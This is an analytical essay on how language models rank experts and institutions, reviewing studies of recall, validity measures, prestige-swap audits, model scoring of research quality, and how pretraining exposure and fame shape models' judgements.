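# How reliably language models rank experts, and how prestige and popularity affect their judgements

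## What a ranking of experts claims and how it can be tested

Language models are programs that learn to predict the next word in very large collections of text. Companies then train them further to answer questions. Users often ask them whom to invite to a panel, which department is strongest in a subject, or whose work deserves trust. A model often replies with an expert ranking, which is a list of people or institutions presented as being in order of expertise in a field.

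If a user asks a language model to "name the five leading experts on X and justify the order from first principles," accepting the answer means accepting four claims: that the five people exist and work on X, that nobody left off the list has a better claim to a place on it, that the five are listed in order of expertise, and that the reasons given are the ones that determined the order, rather than a plausible story made up to fit it. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. For example, the model may list five real specialists in an arbitrary order, or give a good order but justify it with reasons that played no part in producing it.

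Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) tested a very similar request in *Whose Name Comes Up?*. They asked six models for the five most influential experts among physicists who had published in the journals of the American Physical Society (APS). They also asked each model to rank the names and explain at the end why these people met the criteria. The prompt used the words "leading" scientists in one line, "influential" experts in the next and "relevance" further down. These are different properties, and the most influential physicist need not be the one who knows the most.

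### Naming people, ordering people and judging work

The request above is an example of naming from memory, where the model receives no candidates and has to produce names from what it learned in training. A person the model never names is left out of the ranking, however good their work is. Barolo and colleagues studied this task, and Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) studied it across 22 models in a follow-up with the same main title, *Whose Name Comes Up?*

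A user can also supply the names and ask only for the order. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, showed a model two names at a time, asked three times which was more popular, and took the majority answer. They then combined the results from all the pairs into a single ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each name a score so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one name is chosen over the other. They asked about popularity, so the study bears only indirectly on expert rankings, but the procedure would work for expertise too.

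The third task is judging supplied work. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, gave models a research question and ten papers, and asked them to pick the paper that best addressed it. Each paper was listed with its title, abstract, authors and their universities, journal or conference, and citation count. The model has some of the work to judge, so it could in principle ignore the names.

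Most of the careful experiments test how models judge work they are given, although most of the interest is in how they name experts from memory. Findings about one task don't necessarily apply to the other. A model might weigh ten abstracts fairly but, when asked to name experts without a list of candidates, still favor the people who appear most often in its training data.

### Expertise, prestige and popularity

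Philosophers have no agreed definition of expertise. A workable one treats it as the capacity to solve problems and answer questions in a field that a layperson could not manage alone. Grundmann, in *Experts*, adds that expertise belongs to a specific domain and differs from a reputation for expertise. He also treats it as comparative, since an expert must know better than laypeople do. A ranking goes further and puts the experts themselves in order, which a comparison with laypeople does not settle.

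Prestige is standing, as shown by marks such as a university, a journal, a prize or a famous name. A prestige cue is such a mark presented alongside a piece of work. Popularity is how widely known someone is. Mozafari and colleagues measured it by visits to a Wikipedia page between July 2015 and December 2024. They distinguished it from pretraining exposure, which is how often a name appears in a model's training text. A person may rank high on either measure and low on the other.

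The Nobel prize shows that expertise, prestige and popularity do not always go together. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton used the phrase "the 41st chair" for the position of people who merit an honour but don't receive it. The phrase refers to the French Academy, which has only forty members and so left out Descartes, Molière and Rousseau. Merton's examples of scientists who missed the Nobel prize in this way include Dmitri Mendeleev and Oswald Avery. Mendeleev had expertise and is also widely known, because schoolchildren learn his name along with the periodic table. Avery, whose laboratory showed that DNA carries genetic information, had expertise but is not well known outside biology.

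Merton held that the prize committees had very seldom honoured inferior work. He attributed their omissions partly to misjudgement but mostly to the fixed number of places, which shuts out people of equal merit whenever a generation is rich in talent. So winning the prize is good evidence that someone is an expert, but not winning it is weak evidence that they aren't. A list of "the top five" has the same defect. If eight people are about equally good, the list will leave out three of them, however much the model improves.

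### Repeatable and still wrong

Two properties of a ranking need separate names. Reliability is whether the same question gives the same ranking again. Validity is whether the ranking follows expertise and not something else. (Espín-Noboa and Méndez use "validity" for something narrower, namely whether the model returned a properly formed list at all.)

Reliability is the easier of the two to check, because it only requires repeating the same prompt. Barolo and colleagues sent each of their prompts three times a day for about a month, with the models' temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words, at zero. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The researchers asked for the DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, of one paper by each expert. For experts in physics education research, the model gemma2-9b repeatedly gave the same DOI for every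 author. It had the correct form but belonged to no publication.

If a model ranks one person first on Monday and another first on Tuesday, at least one of the two orders is wrong, unless the field changed overnight or the two people are so close that their order means little. A ranking therefore loses credibility if it changes when the question is repeated, but gains very little by staying the same.

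### What stands in for a correct answer

Validity cannot be tested directly, because nobody has a true ranking to compare with the model's list. According to Computer Weekly's *Can LLMs understand scientists?*, the physics team could not test a scientist's absolute influence because no "ground truth" for it exists. In the top-five task, Barolo and colleagues checked whether the people named were real physicists, but did not score whether they were the right five, on the ground that such rankings are "inherently subjective". That may go a little too far, since any physicist could identify some lists as plainly bad. But competent judges will disagree over how to weigh a theorist against an experimenter, or one great result against thirty years of solid ones, and over where a field ends, so researchers use substitutes for a true ranking.

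Publication databases are the most reliable of these, but they establish the least. The APS records go back to 1893 and can confirm that a person exists, published in a given subfield and was active in a given decade. They can be used to measure factuality, the share of named people who appear in the database and, in stricter versions, also meet the conditions in the request. Barolo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a request for four early-career physicists that is answered with Albert Einstein, John Bardeen, Richard Feynman and Sheldon Cooper. The looser score is 0.75 because Cooper is a television character, and the stricter score is 0 because none of the four was early in his career. Databases also have gaps, so a real scientist who published elsewhere can look invented. Shared names cause the opposite error. Espín-Noboa and Méndez count a match with a namesake as correct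 to avoid rejecting real people, which lets some false names through. They call existence only a baseline and say that bibliometrics, the counting of papers and citations, captures relevance weakly.

Citation counts can at least be used to rank experts. Lisette Espín-Noboa told Computer Weekly that she looked for keynote speakers for a workshop in 2021 on Google Scholar, which sorts people by citations, and found page after page of men. Older researchers have had longer to collect citations, and researchers in large fields have more colleagues who might cite them. The APS records list about 86,000 authors in condensed matter and materials physics and about 1,000 in physics education research, so the best person in the smaller field may rank well below an average one in the larger.

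A deeper problem with citations is that they partly measure fame. Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of well-known scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for comparable contributions. He also proposed that a finding becomes more visible to other scientists when someone of high rank presents it. People cite what they have seen, so a scientist's citation count grows with their fame as well as their work. A model that has merely learned who is famous will therefore do well on a test that scores it against citations.

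One could instead ask experts, whose judgements, unlike citation counts, can be based on reading the work, but names sway them too. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, had researchers review an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student. Smith had more than 54,000 citations and Inoua 42, according to the news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper’s author is famous*. When reviewers saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only Inoua's. The study used one paper in one discipline, but a gap of 42 percentage points is hard to dismiss. Hiding names helps less when experts are asked who the leading people in their field are than when they review a paper, since they will recognise many of those people from their work.

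The remaining test is to make the ranking now and check in ten years who did the important work. This takes a long time, and early recognition may help to produce the later success. Merton cites studies by Harriet Zuckerman and by Jonathan and Stephen Cole which found that scientists who won recognition for early research were more productive afterwards. The recognition may have gone to the better scientists, but Merton points out that honoured scientists also get larger facilities, which let them do more. A ranking that followed prestige alone could therefore look accurate ten years later, because prestige had helped the scientists get those facilities.

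### Two measures of agreement

Whatever standard they use, testers need a number for how closely two lists agree. The simplest is Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of names that appear on both lists by the number of different names across the two. Two top-five lists that share three names contain seven different names, so their overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. Even lists that share four of their five names score only 4/6, or about 0.67.

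Both physics audits use this measure. Barolo and colleagues average it over pairs of answers to the same prompt, whereas Espín-Noboa and Méndez compare each answer with the one before it. The second method can miss a slow drift, in which each list resembles the previous one but the last has little in common with the first.

Jaccard overlap ignores order, so a list and its reverse still score a perfect 1. Kendall's tau measures how well the orders match. It is the number of pairs of names that are in the same order on both lists, minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, five names make ten pairs. If one list runs A, B, C, D, E and the other B, A, C, E, D, two pairs are reversed (A and B, D and E) and the other eight are in the same order, so tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Tau ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

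Tau gives every pair equal weight, but people reading a ranking do not. The orders A, B, E, C, D and C, A, B, D, E both score 0.6 against the original, although the first leaves the top two places unchanged and the second puts a new person in the lead. Tau also needs the same names on both lists. If two top-five lists share only three people, it can compare only three pairs, so testing a model that names experts from memory requires both measures.

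Neither number by itself shows whether a ranking is valid. A high score indicates reliability when it compares two answers from one model. If it compares a model's answer with a citation ranking, it shows that the model agrees with the citations, including whatever they reflect besides expertise.

### Changing only the label

There is a way to learn something about validity without a correct answer, and it comes from research on hiring. British sociologists began it in the 1960s, as Riach and Rich, in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, recount. In the first study W. W. Daniel and his colleagues sent matched testers to apply for the same jobs. Of 40 white English testers, 15 received a positive response, against 10 of 40 Hungarians and one of 40 West Indian or Asian testers, according to The British Academy's *How ethnic minorities are still discriminated against in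 the UK job market*. (These were firms that migrants had already accused of discrimination, so the figures do not describe British employers at large.)

Critics objected that no two people are equivalent, and that testers who know a study's purpose may unintentionally act in ways that confirm it. Written applications avoid most of these problems. Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke introduced them in 1969, and Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) ran the best-known version in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*. They sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and assigned the names at random, half of them typical of white Americans and half of African Americans. Applicants with white names needed about 10 résumés for each callback, and applicants with African American names about 15. Because the names were assigned at random, Bertrand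 and Mullainathan could attribute the gap to them without knowing who would have been the best employee.

A counterfactual audit of a language model follows the same logic. It keeps the work the same, changes only a label such as the author's university, and records whether the verdict changes. Jinadu and colleagues kept every title and abstract but swapped the authors, venues and citation counts between high-standing and low-standing papers. The flip rate is the share of recommendations that change after such a swap. The method suits a model better than an employer in one respect, because an employer would notice receiving the same letter under two names, whereas a model that handles each request afresh processes the second without any record of the first.

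A model may answer an identical prompt differently on two occasions, so some picks would flip even if no label changed. A flip rate is therefore most informative alongside a measure of how consistently the model answers the same prompts. The direction of the changes also helps, because random variation gives little reason for picks to move consistently towards the paper with the more prestigious label. Jinadu and colleagues test for this direction.

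Not every flip is a fault. Jinadu and colleagues count flips as bias because their users asked for the paper that best fitted a question, and the model chose by standing without disclosing it. They note that following the citation count would have been correct if the users had asked for highly cited work. A selective journal's name may also give some information about quality that an abstract leaves out. A request for "the leading experts" is ambiguous because "leading" can mean most able or most eminent, though a user who adds "from first principles" is presumably asking for more than eminence.

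The method does not work for the request that opened this section. An experimenter can change the university printed above an abstract, but when a model names people from memory, the prompt contains no such label to change. No edit to the prompt can separate a physicist's name from everything the model learned about that name in training.

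## The case that model rankings carry real information

Language models may learn useful information about experts from their training data. Specialists record their opinions of one another in book reviews, prize citations, obituaries, papers that explain whose method they use and why, and blog posts about results that failed to hold up. Companies train models on more of this kind of text than any person could read. A model's list of the leading people in a subfield could therefore reflect the pooled opinion of many people who know the work.

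That claim is hard to test on people because there is no true ranking to compare against, so the case for it rests on two other points. First, models can to some degree tell better research from worse when they read it, and researchers have measured how well. Second, prestige, which may be much of what a model has learned about a name, is itself evidence of quality.

### Scoring research articles

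The largest tests use the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment used to allocate about £14 billion of funding to British universities. For the 2021 round, 157 institutions submitted their best work from 2014 to 2020. Two experts in the field scored each article for originality, significance and rigour, from one star (nationally recognised) to four (world-leading).

Thelwall (2025, *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations*) gave ChatGPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 107,212 of these articles, with instructions based on those for the human assessors. Because the model often answers the same query differently, he averaged five scores per article. He then compared the model's order with the REF's using Spearman's correlation, which has the same range as Kendall's tau. The correlation with the REF was 0.420 for the model's scores and 0.223 for citation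 rates adjusted for field and year. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, 0.42 means putting about 64% of pairs of articles in the same order as the REF, and 0.223 means about 57%. Guessing would give 50%.

The REF destroyed the scores of individual articles, so Thelwall had to use the average score of the department that submitted each one. This probably makes the model look worse than it is, since a brilliant article from a middling department counts as middling. But strong departments may also specialise in topics that the model scores highly regardless of an article's quality, which could explain some of the agreement between its scores and the departmental averages. Thelwall raises this possibility because in one field the model's scores tracked the departmental averages more closely than the experts' own article scores did.

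The departmental results are also public, so the model could have learned them in training, but that seems unlikely to explain much. The prompts named no author, journal or university, and *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) cites tests in which ChatGPT could rarely identify an article's department or journal from its title and abstract. In a smaller test on 51 articles by one author, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with quality scores that had never been public.

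Newer models do better. Thelwall (2026), in *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality*, added ChatGPT-5 mini and found that it beat citations for departmental averages in 31 of the REF's 34 fields, with a correlation of 0.905 in the best field. Averaging probably helps here, because errors on single articles partly cancel out. This is encouraging for ranking people, who also have many works each, although averaging would not remove a consistent bias toward certain topics.

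However, citations are a fairly easy benchmark to beat. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) compares them with expert scores for 87,739 articles and reports correlations from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on the field. The models' performance varies by field too. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024), an early test on up to 200 articles per field, reports correlations from 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience down to 0.08 in philosophy. The correlation for clinical medicine was slightly negative, but became positive in a later, larger sample. Physics is the main field in which citations clearly outperform ChatGPT-4o, which is awkward because both audits of models that name experts from memory concern physicists.

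Fields with rival schools may have no single order of quality. Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2026), in *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, had ChatGPT score 1,490 sociology articles while playing a follower of the article's school, an opponent of it, or neither. ChatGPT gave only slightly higher scores as a follower than in the neutral role, but as an opponent it sometimes gave substantially lower ones. A user who mentions their own allegiance might therefore get a different judgement of the same work.

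The model's guesses about research quality contain information, because they indicate it better than citation rates do in most fields. Thelwall does not claim that the model assesses research the way a referee does. He thinks it is "only guessing" at quality, since it is given only the abstract and performs worse with the full text.

The test closest to ranking institutions used a different part of the REF, the statements in which departments describe their own research environment. Thelwall (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, found that scores from ChatGPT-4o mini correlated with the experts' scores at above 0.7 in 14 fields and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13. He thought these correlations were still too weak for ChatGPT to replace the experts entirely. The model was also given each department's statement, which a user who simply asks for the strongest departments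 does not supply.

### How models compare with human judges

A model can beat citation counts without matching experts. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compares three ways of getting scores from models with human reviewers' scores, using citations 17 months later as the test. The human scores correlated with citations at 0.568 and the best model method at 0.380. For the other two methods, most of the correlation disappeared once the analysis controlled for the human score, so those methods had picked up little that the reviewers had missed. The sample was only 126 papers from one venue, and citations are a poor basis for comparing models with reviewers, for the reasons already given.

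The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal* reports a pilot that compared GPT-5.2 Pro's ratings of 55 papers with expert ratings rather than citations. The experts were paid by The Unjournal to evaluate research in economics and policy. Their ratings and the model's had correlations of between about 0.4 and 0.6. Some gaps were wide. For example, the experts put one paper on forest regrowth at the 50th percentile, and a GPT-5 model put it at the 87th.

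Models did much worse on a test of research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton recruited ten researchers with experience in AI safety to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues used these scores to build 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Models had to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred. Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and the other 18 models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher agreed with the preference 77% of the time.

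The human figure applies only to clear cases. Before discussion, and without the filter for confidence, the researchers agreed with each other on just 53% of pairs, so on most proposals there was hardly any agreement for a model to match. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences. A reader of the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objected that the humans had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models could not search the web. These are fair complaints about how much the test can establish, but they don't excuse the models' performance. Swapping the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, though the order has nothing to do with research judgement. Kimi K3 reached 66% when its prompt included examples of the researchers' past judgements, but Baig and colleagues found that models often used such examples to work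 out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Agreement with experts is also an odd measure of a model's judgement if the model might know better than they do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scored judgement by results instead. A model proposed experiments on eight problems in AI research, a second model ran them, and the first used the results to choose what to try next. Twenty-four human experts did the same tasks, and the best human attempt on each set the standard. Opus 5.5 reached equivalent scores 2.3 times as efficiently in computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). So at least one model has better judgement than strong specialists about which experiments to run, in one field and with quick feedback.

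Without the feedback, the advantage is harder to find. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six recent models to each propose five experiments based on a new paper and rank them before any were run. Three models, two of them among the six, later judged the results. The six models' top choices were better than random picks at matching the experiment the judges valued most, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the experiment each model had written down first. Ranking from memory resembles this test more than the previous one, since the model gets no results that would help it correct a bad choice.

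### From judging texts to ranking people

None of these experiments required a model to name anyone. To do that, a model must recall who works in the field, have learned enough about each person's work, and combine decades of papers into one judgement per person. A model that scores abstracts well could still fail at any of these steps.

Comparing experts is also harder at the top of a field. Much of the correlation across all the articles in a field comes from telling strong work from weak, but the candidates for a top-five list are all strong. Human judges in Baig and colleagues' study agreed reliably only when the gap was at least two points out of five, and the fifth and sixth best people in a field will rarely be that far apart. The evidence on texts makes it plausible that a model's rankings of people contain real information, but it doesn't measure how much.

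### Prestige as evidence

A model's ranking could still be useful even if the model does not assess the work itself and only repeats what it has learned about people's standing. The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained why in his 2001 paper *Experts*. He asked how a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another when the two disagree, without first becoming an expert.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence. One is the experts' arguments. A novice usually cannot check the premises, but may notice that one side answers every objection while the other never does. A quick and polished delivery is weaker evidence, since coached witnesses have that too. The novice can also ask how many other experts agree with each side, and how people who know the field rate the two. Goldman counts credentials, such as degrees and professional posts, among these ratings. Another source is evidence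 of the experts' interests and biases. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

The last source, and perhaps the best in Goldman's view, is track record. Someone who cannot judge an expert's answers when they are given can still check some of them later. Few people can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject.

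Most prestige cues are the same kind of evidence as agreement and credentials. When someone holds a chair at a strong university, a committee of specialists has compared the candidates and chosen that person, so a novice who trusts the title is indirectly trusting people who read the work. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether assessing experts reliably leads to a better justified judgement. But most novices would otherwise have to settle the technical question themselves, which is even less promising.

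Goldman warns that, in a head count of experts, an extra expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would be less likely to agree when the first is wrong. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each of two experts accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If the first accepts it, the probability that it is true rises to 80%. If the second has examined the matter independently and agrees, the probability rises to about 94%. If the second just repeats whatever the first believes, it stays at 80%, and a thousand more followers would not change it. Goldman shows that the same can happen when the copying is imperfect. Someone who echoes the first expert only 40% of the time also adds nothing if they are as likely to do so when the claim is false as when it is true.

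The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should presume independence until they have a reason not to. Goldman replied that two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. Honours may depend on one another in a similar way. If a fellowship helped someone win a prize, and the prize helped them get a chair, the three honours may reflect little more than one committee's opinion.

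This warning matters more for a language model than for Goldman's novice, who might ask where an opinion came from. If a hundred web pages repeat a university's press release about its "world-leading" chemist, they contain one opinion, from a source with an interest in promoting the chemist. Learning to predict text doesn't obviously lead a model to count that opinion only once, which is why pretraining exposure is central to the case that rankings mostly measure fame.

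### How much weight prestige deserves

A constructed example shows how much a careful judge can learn from an institution's name. Two researchers each produce work that scores 70 out of 100. Past work from the first researcher's institution averages 60, and past work from the second's averages 50. Within each institution, the true quality of people's work varies around the average with a standard deviation of 10. The score also has an error with a standard deviation of 10.

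The best estimate lies between the score and the institution's average. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the share of the weight that goes to the score is

s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the spread within the institution and e is the error in the score. With both at 10, the share is 100/200, or one half, so the estimates are 65 and 60. The judge has good reason to put the first researcher ahead although their work scored the same. A high score from a noisy test is partly luck, and luck is the likelier explanation where high quality is rarer.

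If a more careful reading reduces the judge's error to 5, the score's share rises to 100/125, or 80%, and the estimates become 68 and 66.

| Error in the score | Weight on the score | First researcher | Second researcher | Score the second needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 62 | 54 | 110 |
| 10 | 50% | 65 | 60 | 80 |
| 5 | 80% | 68 | 66 | 72.5 |

The last column shows how many extra points the second researcher needs to make up for being at a less prestigious institution. Two and a half are enough when the evidence about the work is good, but when it is poor, even the maximum score of 100 is too low. Prestige should count for less as evidence about the work improves, and a judge who has read everything carefully should hardly need it.

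The calculation also depends on the averages being right. If the second institution's reputation suggests an average of 40 when the true average is 50, then with an error of 10 the estimate for its researcher wrongly drops from 60 to 55. The scores must also come from judges who did not see the names. The reviewers who rated Vernon Smith's paper much more highly than Sabiou Inoua's had already counted the author's standing, so adjusting their scores for it would count it twice.

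### When a prestige cue distorts a ranking

A famous university can therefore influence a model's ranking without distorting it. Such a prestige cue distorts the ranking only when the user has excluded it or when the model gives it more weight than the available evidence about the work warrants.

The first case holds even if the cue is informative. A user may want to find people whom the usual lists overlook, or may already know where everyone works and want a judgement that doesn't depend on it. If an editor asks for a verdict on the argument alone, and the model also weighs the author's university without saying so, the editor hasn't received what they asked for, even if the verdict is accurate.

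The second case is a matter of degree and harder to establish. If the two researchers have equal scores, they still end up two points apart even when the error is only 5, so swapping their institutions would rightly reverse their order. It is therefore only weak evidence of distortion if a label changes the model's verdict on two nearly equal papers. The evidence is much stronger if the label makes the model rank a paper that plainly fails to answer the question above one that does, or if the label's effect stays the same when the model gets better evidence about the work.

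When a model ranks experts from memory, an outsider can't see how much information the model has about each person's work or how much weight it gives to their prestige. Users would need to know both before calling the ranking distorted, unless they have ruled out prestige as a criterion, in which case they can object to any influence it has.

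## The case that model rankings mostly measure fame

A language model learns about people by predicting text that mentions them, and some names appear in that text far more often than others. This difference alone could produce much of a ranking of experts, even if the model never compares anyone's work. Names that appear often are easier to recall. They also come with more praise, since people who write about a famous scientist usually explain what the scientist is famous for. When a user asks for the leading experts in a field, the model recalls these names first and ranks them near the top because of the praise.

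The evidence for these steps is uneven. Researchers have tested recall most thoroughly. A smaller test looked at whether a famous name earns higher ratings, but it used celebrities instead of scientists. Models' lists of scholars lean towards well-known people, though that could be because well-known people are often good. For the final step, Mozafari and colleagues counted how often names appear in a model's training text and compared the counts with the model's rankings, but they asked the model about popularity, not expertise.

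### Which researchers a model recognises

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether 140 models recognised 345 computer scientists. Each model had to give the person's subfield and name one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work, or answer that it didn't know. Another model checked the answers against publication records. The correlation between a researcher's citations and how often models recognised them was 0.575.

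| Citations | Researchers | Average recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 36 | 7% |
| 100–499 | 78 | 16% |
| 500–999 | 47 | 24% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 41 | 52% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% |

Models recognize researchers steadily more often as citations rise, but they still failed to recognize those in the most cited group about four times in ten. Citations and the h-index (the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each) together explain only about 35% of the variation in recognition.

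Recognition also depends on things that have little to do with expertise. After controlling for citations, Li found a recognition rate of 22.6% for researchers with common East Asian names and 44.6% for those with distinctive names. Text about someone with a common name is hard to tell apart from text about their namesakes. Sharing a name doesn't make someone a worse scientist, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Models also recognised programming-language researchers 44% of the time and computer architects only 18%, although the architects had slightly more citations on average. Li suspects that some subfields generate more tutorials, course notes and blog posts than others, but did not measure this.

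Creating a well-known tool helps a researcher get recognised most of all. Tri Dao, who created FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up language models, had about 3,000 citations in Li's data and a recognition rate of 100%. Dan Suciu, a database researcher with about 24,000 citations, had a rate of 18%. These citation counts can be wrong, because OpenAlex, the source of the citations, sometimes merges people who share a name. In a small audit, most of the highly cited systems researchers whom models rarely recognised owed their high counts to namesakes in fields such as chemistry and medicine. Such errors probably make the link between citations and recognition look weaker than it is.

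Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, extended the test to 4,685 people and things. Their measure, NameRank, is the share of 36 models that can state a specific, correct fact about a person or thing beyond what the question reveals. Fictional people scored close to zero, so made-up answers were rarely counted as correct.

Projects scored higher than their creators in seven of ten pairs, and the exceptions involved prominent figures such as Andrej Karpathy. Tianshou, a software library for training models by trial and error, scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. On average, mentioning the project in the question did not affect whether models recognised its creator. A model may therefore describe a method in detail but still leave its inventor off a list of experts on it.

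Li and Shi's results also suggest that models don't simply reward prestige. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored only 0.12, compared with 0.40 for ordinary working researchers, 0.53 for winners of best-paper awards and 0.98 for Nobel laureates in physics. Li and Shi conclude that a credential spreads a person's name only when it comes with a named piece of work. Even an honour that is very hard to win seems to do little for recognition if few people write about it.

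Among researchers with similar citation counts, models recognised those at MIT and Berkeley more often than those at UC San Diego and UC Irvine. Li and Shi attribute this to denser coverage on the English-language web. That is plausible, but the universities might also differ in ways that citation counts don't measure.

Where people publish may also matter. Readers of the blog Overcoming Bias compared their scores on a website that rates how well models recall people. One attributed high scores to short, free web pages, which are easier to collect as training data than paywalled papers or books. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests how a model could learn almost nothing about a respected scholar.

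Better models may not solve the problem. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models name an author more accurately when the author has more Google hits, and that this relationship was strongest in the most accurate models.

A model cannot list someone it doesn't recognise, so all of this is evidence about who gets onto a list. It is weaker evidence about how a model orders the people it does recognise.

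### Whether a famous name earns a higher rating

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked three models to rate job applicants' suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, using only a short profile of each applicant. Some applicants shared a name with one of 995 public figures, and others had invented names. When the profile mentioned only hobbies, a famous name raised the rating by 0.22 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.28 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Wang and Song report no such increase for the third model, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

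These effects are small, and most of the public figures were actors, athletes, musicians or politicians. Another of Wang and Song's tests suggests that models are most likely to use what they have learned about a name when the text lacks the information they need. The models had to label facts such as a person's occupation from a short text. They always followed the text when it contradicted what they had learned about the famous person with that name. When the text left the occupation out, the correct label was "cannot determine", but Luna gave the famous person's real occupation 17 percentage points more often than it gave the same label to someone with an invented name.

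When a model ranks experts from memory, the prompt contains none of their work, so fame could affect these rankings more than it affects the model's verdicts on papers included in the prompt.

### Counting mentions in the training text

Most companies keep their training data private, so outsiders can't count how often a name appears in it. The Allen Institute for AI makes the training data for its OLMo models public. Mozafari and colleagues searched all 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train two of these models. The models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

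The researchers drew 5,000 names at random from the database Wikidata in each of five categories: people, places, organisations, works of art and products. They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous alternative names, such as "us" for the United States, then counted mentions of each name and its remaining alternatives. They kept the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned names in each category, or 2,000 in all. Comparing every pair among the original names would have taken about 750 million prompts.

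The models judged popularity in two ways. In the direct test, a model scored each name three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged the scores. In the pairwise test, it chose the more popular of two names, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a ranking.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each name a strength. If one name has strength a and another has strength b, the probability of choosing the first is

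a / (a + b).

Suppose a language model compares each pair of three chemists 15 times. It chooses Ana over Ben 10 times, Ben over Cleo 10 times and Ana over Cleo 12 times. Strengths of 4 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 1 for Cleo fit these results exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) = 10/15, 2/(2 + 1) = 10/15 and 4/(4 + 1) = 12/15. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well.

The method assumes that one number per person can explain all the choices. If the language model chose Ana over Ben, Ben over Cleo and Cleo over Ana, each by 10 to 5, the method would give all three equal strengths, and the result would not show that the choices were circular.

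The next table shows the results for people. Each figure is a correlation with the number of mentions in the training text, and the last two columns are for the larger model.

| People compared | Wikipedia page views | Direct scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 200 most mentioned | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 200 least mentioned | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Pairwise choices followed exposure more closely than direct scores did, except among the least mentioned people, and even in that group they did so on average across the five categories. For all 400 people, the smaller model's correlations with exposure were 0.82 for pairwise choices and 0.73 for direct scores.

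The figure of 0.84 makes the model look more discerning than it is, because the sample joins two extremes. Suppose that a judge always put the 200 most mentioned people above the 200 least mentioned but ordered each group at random. The correlation would already be 0.75. With the groups fully separated, the overall figure is

0.75 + 0.25 × (the average correlation within the two groups).

The within-group correlations of 0.60 and 0.14 average 0.37, which gives 0.84, the same as the reported figure. So most of the headline result comes from telling famous people from obscure ones. A user who asks for the top five chemists wants a much finer distinction. The correlation of 0.60 among frequently mentioned people is a better guide to that, and it is still substantial.

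Mozafari and colleagues also conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. Their correlations do not quite establish this. They show that the larger model's choices match exposure slightly better than page views do, but not how closely those choices match page views. The study also did not vary exposure, so something that accompanies it, such as the kind of text in which famous people appear, could explain the judgements.

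A bigger difficulty is that the prompt asked which name was more popular. How often a name appears in text is good evidence of popularity, so a model could reasonably rely on it. The study shows that OLMo's judgements of popularity roughly match its training data, but not that OLMo uses those judgements when asked about expertise.

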